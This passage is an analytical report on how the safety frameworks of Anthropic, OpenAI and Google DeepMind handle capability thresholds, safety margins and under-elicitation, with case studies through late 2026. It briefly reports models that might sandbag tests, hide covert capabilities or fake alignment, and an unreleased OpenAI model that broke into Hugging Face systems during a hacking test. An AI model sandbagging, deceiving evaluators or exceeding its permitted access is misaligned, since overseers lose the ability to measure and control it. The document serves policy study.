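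Without a numerical buffer, the fourfold testing interval offered less protection than before. Under version 1.0, a model that narrowly avoided a warning could grow fourfold and still be below the dangerous level, whereas under version 2.2 the same growth could take a model from just below the threshold to well past it. Anthropic acknowledged the problem in another footnote. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy, could limit further training of such a model but did not have to.

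Version 2.2 had the strictest rule for uncertain evidence. If Anthropic could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it, applying the ASL-3 safeguards and checking that the model did not need ASL-4. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the evidence was good enough. If they recognised that the tests were inconclusive, the company had to add safeguards, but weak elicitation could still falsely reassure them that the model was far enough below the threshold.

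### Safeguards before a proven crossing

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards, the first time it had applied them to a model. The threshold for these safeguards was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it could not clearly rule out this ability in Opus 4, as it had for all its earlier models, but it had not established that the model had it. It described the safeguards as precautionary and provisional, and ruled out the need for ASL-4.

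Anthropic satisfied the inequality by applying the safeguards early instead of proving that the model was below the threshold. Version 2.2 had already noted that there might be a long period in which Anthropic could neither show that models were close to a threshold nor rule out the risk.

The safeguards include classifiers that block dangerous conversations, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and tighter security for the weights. Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security requirement on 14 May, eight days before the release, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the danger at this threshold comes from many people getting unguarded access, which is more likely through a jailbreak than through theft. That is plausible, but it also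 means that a developer can make crossing a threshold less demanding by changing the safeguards.

For AI research, Version 2.2 set one threshold at the point where a model could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for Anthropic. In February 2026 the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. But Anthropic also wrote that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

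METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* gives an idea of how subjective the assessment was. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too near the top for the tests to register further gains. Anthropic therefore based its determination mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. The assessment did consider what modest improvements in scaffolding or tools might add over the next three months. That is a real allowance for *G*, although it depended on the opinions of a few employees.

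On a strict reading of version 2.2, such thin evidence might have counted as a failure to show that the model was below the threshold. This would have made fairly little practical difference, because crossing the threshold required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that it had reduced the risk from a model pursuing misaligned goals to an acceptable level. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

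### Reports on the whole risk

Two weeks later, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The new version also introduced Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic deals with its legal duties in separate compliance documents.

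Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model that Anthropic has released, plus any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. It sets out the evidence on each threat and the safeguards in place, gives an overall assessment, and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than those already covered, it must also analyse that model separately.

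Version 3.4 contains no safety margin or elicitation standard in its main text or appendices. The appendices cover competitors and the old safety levels, and the sixfold buffer appears only in the changelog. The closest thing to an elicitation rule is a promise to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, for instance through capability tests. Because each report covers all released models, Anthropic has to reconsider older models as techniques improve, but it has not promised to rerun their tests with the new techniques.

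Version 3.4 also no longer has version 2.2's rule that an inconclusive assessment leads to stronger safeguards. A Risk Report must discuss whether Anthropic believes it has crossed a threshold, but an inconclusive assessment may lead only to a discussion of the uncertainty.

Some protection against under-elicitation remains. Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 because of a weapons threshold, and it plans to maintain or improve them for that threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, counts this among the commitments that don't depend on competitors. As long as the safeguards stay on, underestimating a model's capabilities at that threshold does little harm.

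An underestimate matters more at the next weapons threshold, where a model could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic would extend its protections to more kinds of use if it recognised this ability in a model, but those uses might remain unprotected if weak elicitation hid it. Anthropic also recommends much stronger security across the industry at this level, but does not commit to providing it unilaterally.

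The definitions of the misalignment and automated AI research thresholds allow for uncertainty, unlike those of the two weapons thresholds. The misalignment threshold applies when it is plausible that an AI system could carry out catastrophic sabotage, so Anthropic doesn't need to demonstrate the ability. The automated AI research threshold can apply when Anthropic expects progress to accelerate, before it has observed the acceleration.

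### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers its models as of mid-July, including Mythos 5 and a model known only as Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Model 2 appears to be more powerful, and Anthropic did not plan to release it.

The report's section on misalignment covers the possibility that tests understate a model's abilities. Anthropic's argument relies partly on its models being unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The company says this could be wrong because the models might have stronger covert capabilities or recognise tests more often than it believes, or because their abilities might change suddenly with scale. A larger token budget would not necessarily correct for a model that hides its abilities, so these doubts belong in the allowance for uncertainty,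 *U*.

Anthropic raised its overall rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and, as Axios reports, cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company added that its own arguments probably still supported "very low". Choosing a rating one step worse than its analysis suggested works like a safety margin expressed in words. Version 3.4 of the policy did not require that step and does not require Anthropic to repeat it.

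Anthropic was less certain about AI research. Benzinga (2026), a financial news outlet, reports that Claude was writing a large majority of the code merged into Anthropic's production software. Anthropic believed that AI assistance had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed. It was less confident of this than before, partly because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

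METR reviewed this part of the report with access to unpublished material. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic had publicly put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated that the figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.

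A measured value of 1.97 is only 1.5% below a threshold of 2. Very few estimates of a company's rate of progress are that precise, so any reasonable allowance for uncertainty would have put the result above 2. The threshold has other conditions, and most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed it by July. But version 2.2 would have required Anthropic to show that a crossing was unlikely, which is a much higher standard.

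### A threshold met on expectations

Under version 3.4, Anthropic can reach the AI research threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, which Anthropic defines as two years of normal progress in one year. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, this would mean growth of about 81-fold (nine times nine) in a year.

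For the second route, Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling. It compares the rate with both what it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has observed without such help. Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

Anthropic announced in its investor prospectus, filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, that it had met this threshold. Zinner compares three versions of the passage. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might imminently meet the threshold. On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our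 overall rate of progress".

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model and its tests, is dated a day earlier. In it, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The model also did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. As Zinner observes, the card's statement is compatible with the filing's, since the card concerns one existing model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

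Letting expectations count toward the threshold is sensible because measurements come late. By the time test results show that progress has doubled, the research behind them is finished. Acting on an expected crossing gives the company time to prepare, much as the sixfold buffer was meant to. Anthropic put the forecast of later gains into the threshold and acted on it, which it had not been willing to do with its informal forecasts under version 2.2.

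Outsiders cannot check the forecast, whereas under version 1.0 anyone could calculate the remaining margin by dividing six by four. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including forecasts for future models, to avoid helping other developers. Zinner says the filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

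The consequences are also unclear. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of its models' alignment. An independent review of the Risk Report is compulsory if the report has significant redactions and covers a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that crosses the AI research threshold. Anthropic has declared the threshold met on the basis of models it expects to have, so it is unclear whether any current model fits the definition. In the November filing, the company said it was still evaluating the implications.

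### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main argument for the 2026 redesign, given in version 3.0, was that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

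A second reason was that it was hard to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. According to *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*, Anthropic had hoped that predefined thresholds would prompt the whole industry to act together. But models entered a "zone of ambiguity", in which they seemed close to a threshold but nobody could say whether they had crossed it. Anthropic had also found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid for future models.

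In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He saw flexibility as the basic principle of the new design. That is a serious objection to any safety policy, because a promise is most useful when it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic could answer that it always reserved the right to revise the policy, but people who chose to work there or support it because of the promise to pause had little reason to expect this revision.

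The argument about competition is a much better reason to avoid pauses and costly safeguards than to leave out a margin or an elicitation standard. Anthropic could refuse to pause alone and still publish how wide a margin it keeps and how hard its staff try to draw out a model's abilities, since competitors would gain little from either.

The measurement problem justifies giving up a precise number, which Anthropic had already done in 2024, but not the rule about doubt, which was meant for ambiguous cases. Anthropic applied the safeguards to Opus 4 when it could not tell whether the model had crossed the threshold. The rule would have been far more expensive to follow at higher thresholds, where the safeguards include protecting the weights from state-level attackers, so cost probably explains the rule's disappearance better than ambiguity does.

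The new design has nevertheless produced more information. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the August report, Mowshowitz wrote that he had been wrong to be sceptical and that Anthropic had revealed a good deal that it did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. METR's figure of 1.97 also came from an outside review of a Risk Report. An independent estimate of how close a developer is to its own threshold is useful even if the developer withholds much of the evidence. It would be more useful if the policy required Anthropic to act when an estimate is that close to the threshold.

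Anthropic has since slowed down without such a requirement. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Under version 3.4, meeting the AI research threshold does not by itself require a pause. Anthropic chose when to pause these releases and can choose when to resume them.

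## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the measured score as a lower bound

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it with version 2 in April 2025. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that any single round of elicitation gives "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a frontier model may do once people use it. It also says that OpenAI's assessments take this uncertainty into account, but it contains no numerical safety margin.

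Version 2 of the framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with two capability thresholds for each. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing such a model. A model reaches Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development as well. In biology, a model is High if it can help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

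### How hard the testers must try

OpenAI wants its tests to approximate the full capability that the adversary in its threat model could extract. Testers use the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses the test questions, and the best available scaffolds. They also account for the access users will have, for example by fine-tuning the model if OpenAI plans to release its weights.

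This demanding standard specifies whose abilities the testers should imitate. But the best scaffold available to OpenAI may not be the best one in existence. When OpenAI released GPT-5, XBOW already had a private hacking system in which the model performed better than OpenAI's own tests suggested.

The rule on fine-tuning is narrower than before. In the 2023 version, OpenAI promised to test models fine-tuned for the particular misuse, whether or not it planned to release the weights, and to repeat its tests whenever effective compute doubled. Version 2 has neither promise. OpenAI explained that reasoning techniques could now unlock new abilities with less training, so it was releasing models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up. Dropping the tests of fine-tuned models is defensible for a model that stays on OpenAI's servers, where OpenAI controls who can fine-tune it,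 but harder to defend if someone steals the weights, a case that version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy told testers to consider.

Version 2 doesn't set a date for retesting a released model. OpenAI says it will watch for better elicitation techniques and reassess its tests "as needed". It forecasts which models might become dangerous during training to help decide when to start testing. These forecasts don't cover how much more capability outsiders will get from a finished model, the later gain *G* in the inequality.

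### What follows from a lower bound

If a measured score is only a lower bound, a score below the threshold is very weak evidence that the model's real ability is also below it until someone estimates how far that ability might exceed the score. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, criticizes the clause on these grounds, arguing that tests do give a lower bound but the whole point of running them is to get an upper bound.

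OpenAI decides in stages whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. It first runs a set of automated tests on every covered model. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance to show that the model may have reached a capability threshold. A committee of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the results. It can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for deeper research such as laboratory studies. If the scores are below the indicative thresholds, the group may recommend no further action.

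An indicative threshold could include a safety margin if OpenAI set it low enough. For three of its biology tests, OpenAI sets the threshold at the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. This may be too high to protect against misuse by novices, who could gain a great deal from a model that troubleshoots laboratory work as well as an average expert. But answering written questions is easier than guiding a beginner through an experiment, so a model might reach the threshold before it can give novices that much help. To determine whether the threshold leaves any margin, someone would have to measure how much a model with a given score helps novices.

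OpenAI also says it wants tests with high precision and high recall, meaning few false alarms and few missed threshold crossings. A safety margin gives up some precision for recall, because a lower trigger flags more of the dangerous models but also more of the harmless ones. OpenAI doesn't say how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one miss.

The framework has a more specific rule for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms in a test. OpenAI may respond by finding an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging or by using a conservative upper bound on what the model would otherwise have scored. This is the right kind of correction, but it applies only to sandbagging, and version 2 has no equivalent for scaffolds that nobody has built yet.

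Everything else depends on judgement. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can reject. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) reaches the conclusion in its title by analysing which actions version 2 requires and which it only allows or encourages. OpenAI's decisions are therefore a better guide than the framework to what the company means by taking uncertainty into account.

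### ChatGPT Agent, rated High without proof

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on a virtual computer. It was the first product OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and was applying safeguards as a precaution. The safeguards included training the model to refuse, automated monitors that check conversations as they happen, and bans for users who seek dangerous help.

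OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in June 2025 the company's models were approaching the High threshold in biology and that it had begun to prepare safeguards. Under Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding.

Like Anthropic with Claude Opus 4 two months earlier, OpenAI applied the safeguards early instead of estimating *G* and *U*. But Anthropic's rules required it to treat the threshold as crossed if it could not show that the model was safely below it. OpenAI had no such rule, so its Safety Advisory Group could have responded to the same evidence by asking for more research or finding that the model had not crossed the threshold.

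OpenAI later took a similar approach to hacking. In December 2025, the company was assuming that new models could pose a High risk and was strengthening them for defensive work (Coulton, 2025). Two months later, it released the first model it treated as High risk in cybersecurity.

### gpt-oss, fine-tuned for the worst case

Early safeguards don't work for a model that anyone can download, because users can remove the refusals and run the model without monitors. OpenAI had to deal with this before it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, on 5 August 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss themselves to estimate what capabilities an attacker could add that way, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

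OpenAI assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and good training infrastructure. It first trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing. It then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on practice tasks, to make the model as capable as possible in biology. These tasks related to creating biological threats, and the model had a web browser available. For hacking, OpenAI trained the model on security puzzles in a programming environment.

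OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with its own o3, whose weights are not public, and with open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High in both areas. Compared with the other open models, it might have slightly increased the biological capability available to the public, but did not substantially advance that capability. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High even after this training, and OpenAI released it.

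This study is OpenAI's best answer to under-elicitation, because it replaced part of *G* with a measurement. Most outsiders could not match OpenAI's training methods, so the fine-tuned score is probably close to what a capable attacker could have achieved at the time. However, *G* has no end date for published weights, and the study could not measure techniques that appeared later.

The comparison with o3 is a weaker part of the argument. If o3 is below High and gpt-oss is below o3, then gpt-oss is below High, but OpenAI rated o3 using tests that gave only a lower bound on its capabilities. OpenAI said its models were approaching the High threshold in June 2025, when o3 was among the strongest of them. The study is good evidence that gpt-oss was no more dangerous than o3, but much weaker evidence of how far either was from the threshold.

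The comparison with other open models measures how much danger a release adds, not whether the model is over the threshold. If equally capable weights are already public, releasing another set adds little danger, even if all of them are over the threshold. That is a reasonable argument about one release, but if every developer used it, public capability could rise in small steps without any one release counting as a significant increase.

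METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed the method before the release. According to OpenAI's model card, the outside experts made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 marked as highly urgent. OpenAI clarified what resources it assumed an attacker would have, tested how scores rose with more computing time, and checked its fine-tuning settings with other researchers at the company.

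OpenAI rejected a proposal from reviewers to use better agent scaffolding on all the threat-related tests. It said it had run some experiments with better scaffolding and expected limited gains from repeating all the tests. That may be right for biology questions, but other testers' hacking results give reason for doubt. Reviewers also wanted to drop ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory instructions, because it covers real troubleshooting incompletely. OpenAI kept it because removing it would have left a gap.

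### A correction for refusals

OpenAI was still using ProtocolQA in September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable broadly deployed model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats that evaluations give a lower bound on capability, and lists better prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs and different scaffolding as ways to elicit more. It also contains the clearest example of OpenAI correcting a score for under-elicitation.

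Astra's safety training makes it refuse some biology questions, which lowers its scores. OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer. The table gives the results, in percent, for the four tests related to the High threshold.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Measured score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31 | 55.78 | 63.11 |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54 | 41.36 | 45.37 |
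| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80 | 63.33 | 90.00 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4 | 48.44 | 63.46 |

The correction changed the outcome of the tacit knowledge test, which has 60 questions. The measured score of 63.33% equals 38 correct answers and the corrected score equals 54, so the model refused 16 questions. A tester who ignored the refusals would have found Astra well below the threshold. The corrected score is an upper bound as far as refusals are concerned, because it counts every refused question as correct.

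It doesn't allow for the other sources of improvement listed in the system card. On ProtocolQA, Astra remained 8.63 points below the threshold after the correction, so a 10-point margin would have triggered a warning on that test too. The rating would not have changed, since Astra was already above the thresholds on the other three tests and OpenAI treated it as High. Fourteen months after the decision on ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI again called this a precaution that laboratory studies might reverse.

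A margin would matter more at the Critical threshold in biology, which OpenAI concluded Astra had not reached. One test asks a model to predict how well variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy will package their genetic cargo. Astra's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory results, so a gain of about 14% would bring it to the indicative threshold of 0.600. Astra was further from the threshold on three newer tests.

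OpenAI had reasons for its conclusion beyond the scores. Astra did no better on the virus-shell test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI reports results from a helpful-only version for areas in which it trains its models to refuse. But it described the thresholds as preliminary and compared the scores with them directly. If the scores are lower bounds, ruling out Critical also requires an argument that better elicitation would not add 14%, and OpenAI's explanation does not include one.

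### How Astra became Critical in cybersecurity

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra, which was still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and several days of internal tests. OpenAI introduced stronger isolation, encryption and monitoring, and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

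OpenAI acted before it had proof, but Astra was already in use inside the company. Having no margin at the Critical threshold is a serious weakness because the danger begins during development, and a test that detects the ability only once it exists comes too late to protect work already under way. Version 2 calls for extra safeguards on models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, so a forecast earlier in training could have led OpenAI to apply the same controls sooner.

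Another unreleased OpenAI model had already broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and was still holding back its largest planned run.

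Under version 2, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. On 7 August it said only that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, so this rule did not clearly apply. Under Anthropic's old rule about doubt, OpenAI would have had to halt all development of Astra until it had such a standard. Instead, it paused development only partly and continued some training and testing under stricter controls.

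On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold and that its new safeguards were sufficient for release. The company had restarted the large training run four days earlier. It released Astra on 3 September, but at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities.

The strongest evidence came from tests in which experts supervised Astra but could not give it ideas. Astra worked with up to 64 subagents, copies of the model that take on parts of a task. It found several previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then determined that this version lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. Within 12 hours, it also took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

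A test that stopped after 24 hours would have recorded a failure on the browser. As with AISI's token budgets, too short a time limit can keep testers from seeing the most dangerous ability at all.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test based on known flaws, but OpenAI thought memorized flaws from the training data might have inflated the score. OpenAI therefore built a new version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws that the testers had not planted.

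Irregular also tested the model on challenges involving real software and hardware. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra's success rate at the hard level was 39%, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenges at the top level. According to OpenAI, Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

Read literally, the first condition requires exploits of every severity in many well-protected systems, and this evidence does not quite establish that. OpenAI cautiously assigned the rating anyway, which was sensible given what Astra had done to the browser and the operating system. The effect was similar to that of a safety margin, since the tests had not yet shown everything in the definition.

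### An outside test three months later

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 1 December 2026, bears more on the second condition. It describes attacks on a simulated company network by GPT-6 Astra, its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, and GPT-5.6 Sol. Both Astra models broke in on every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI describes this as a rapid advance in hacking ability since April 2026.

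The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, the hardest network the institute had built. The network had gone through threat modelling and a security review, and its designers had not planted a way in, so the models had to find their own route.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). If the runs were independent, its success rate on this network is above about 78% with 95% confidence. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

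The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Switching off safeguards is right for a capability test, since safeguards may fail. But the lack of defenders and the extra access mean that the success rate would probably be lower against an actively defended company.

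AISI's results on GPT-6 Astra came out about three months after the model's release. If OpenAI had rated the model High in September because of weaker elicitation, customers could have used it with lesser safeguards throughout that time.

### A framework still under revision

In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached Critical before the update. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it needed a broader approach that went beyond the current framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI released Astra two weeks later under the existing thresholds. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) had published in May to meet legal requirements, did not replace version 2, and OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation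 of its approach.

The replacement is likely to rely on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

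OpenAI had introduced safety cases by 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model now needs a review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment.

These measures limit what a model can do if its abilities turn out to be greater than the tests showed. They include neither a safety margin nor a forecast of what better scaffolding or fine-tuning will add. A safety case could include both, since arguing convincingly that a model is below a threshold requires explaining why the testers are unlikely to have missed much.

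OpenAI's closest equivalent to a safety margin is a monitoring rule it announced in August. Automated systems must monitor all reinforcement learning and all tests that involve tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had rated Sol High in cybersecurity, so the monitoring starts a full level below Critical and would still cover a model whose Critical abilities testers had missed. It adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the work it covers. OpenAI has not said how far below Critical it believes Sol to be.

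## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and its alert thresholds

Google DeepMind, the Google laboratory that develops the Gemini models, published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Google has since revised it three times, most recently in April 2026 with version 3.1. The framework's safety margin is an alert threshold, a test score set below the level Google treats as dangerous. When a model reaches this score, the company investigates and prepares safeguards.

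### From a dangerous ability to an alert

Google calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). To set one, it identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the smallest set of abilities the model would need. For cybersecurity, Google studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years. Outside or in-house experts estimated what each stage of an attack had cost, and Google estimated how much of that stage AI could automate. A model reaches the cybersecurity CCL if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale.

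Google then builds tests, which it calls early warning evaluations, for the abilities involved. The cybersecurity tests are hacking challenges that cover scouting a target, building tools, using tools and staying hidden.

The last step is to choose the alert threshold. It has to be low enough that a model will set off the alert in one round of tests before it can reach the CCL and go unnoticed until the next. Suppose a score of 80 on an invented test corresponds to the CCL, and the scores of new models rise by 5 points a month. If Google tests every three months, scores can rise by 15 points between tests, so the alert threshold can be no higher than 65. If it tests every six months, the threshold has to come down to 50. In symbols,

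*A* ≤ *T* − *r* × *t*

where *A* is the alert threshold, *T* is the score that corresponds to the CCL, *r* is the rate at which scores rise and *t* is the time between tests. The margin therefore gets wider when progress speeds up or tests become less frequent. The formula leaves no room for weak elicitation, which would require a lower alert threshold.

### Six times the compute, or three months

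In version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It would design tests that it was confident a model would pass before coming within either of those intervals of a CCL.

This made the buffer at least as wide as the interval between tests, but not necessarily wider. If a CCL lay at 600 units of effective compute, the alert had to trigger by 100 units. A model just short of that, at 99, could reach 594 before Google tested it again, only 1% below the CCL. Anthropic's first policy had the same sixfold buffer but a fourfold testing interval, so a comparable model would still be a factor of 1.5 below the threshold at its next test.

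Google instead allowed for better elicitation in its definition of capability, which included any ability that would result from "reasonably foreseeable" fine-tuning and scaffolding. In the inequality *M* + *G* + *U* < *T*, this moves the foreseeable part of the later gain *G* into the measured capability *M*, so testers have to measure or estimate it before they compare the model with the threshold. Gains from an unforeseen technique would still have to fit within the buffer, which might be almost used up just before a test.

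If a model set off an alert before the safeguards were ready, Google would pause further development or deployment, or take other measures such as writing more precise tests. From the beginning, therefore, Google could use a harder test instead of pausing.

Google planned to have this system working by early 2025. In February 2025 it published version 2.0 of the framework, which also dealt with deceptive alignment, the risk that a model only pretends to share its developers' aims (AGORA, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, 2025).

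### Retesting when the model changes

Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) omits both testing intervals. Google assesses each new frontier model for its first external release, and assesses a later version only if it has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better.

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds a second condition for later versions, which is that Google must believe the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Google bases this judgement partly on general benchmarks and the model's size and origin, and may run a light version of the early warning tests to confirm it. It can also skip the full assessment before a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers.

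| | Version 1.0 (May 2024) | Version 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Google retests | Sixfold rise in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress | New model, or a version that performs materially better | New model, or a version whose gains could undermine the earlier judgement |
| Size of the buffer | At least as wide as the testing interval | No figure | No figure, but alerts come "marginally earlier" than CCLs |
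| Elicitation | "Reasonably foreseeable" fine-tuning and scaffolding | "Appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations" | The same, plus "inference compute" |
| Alert far from the CCL | No special rule | Google may add more assessments | Google may change the alert threshold |

In both recent versions of the framework, Google may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds "if the rate of progress suggests our safety buffer is no longer adequate". This is the right response to faster progress, but Google does not say how wide an adequate buffer is, and outsiders can't work it out without a fixed testing interval.

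The new retesting rules also depend on Google changing its models. Outsiders who build a better scaffold around an unchanged Gemini model may raise its abilities without prompting a new assessment. Google monitors its products after release and learns from incidents, but neither version of the framework sets a date for retesting a released model.

In its elicitation, Google now tries to assess the systems that people will "likely" build with a model. This is narrower than covering every foreseeable system, since a determined attacker's custom scaffold may be foreseeable but not likely. Version 3.1 partly compensates by tying the choice of scaffolding to specific threats. It also mentions inference compute (test-time compute), which is an improvement given how much AISI's larger token budgets raised hacking scores.

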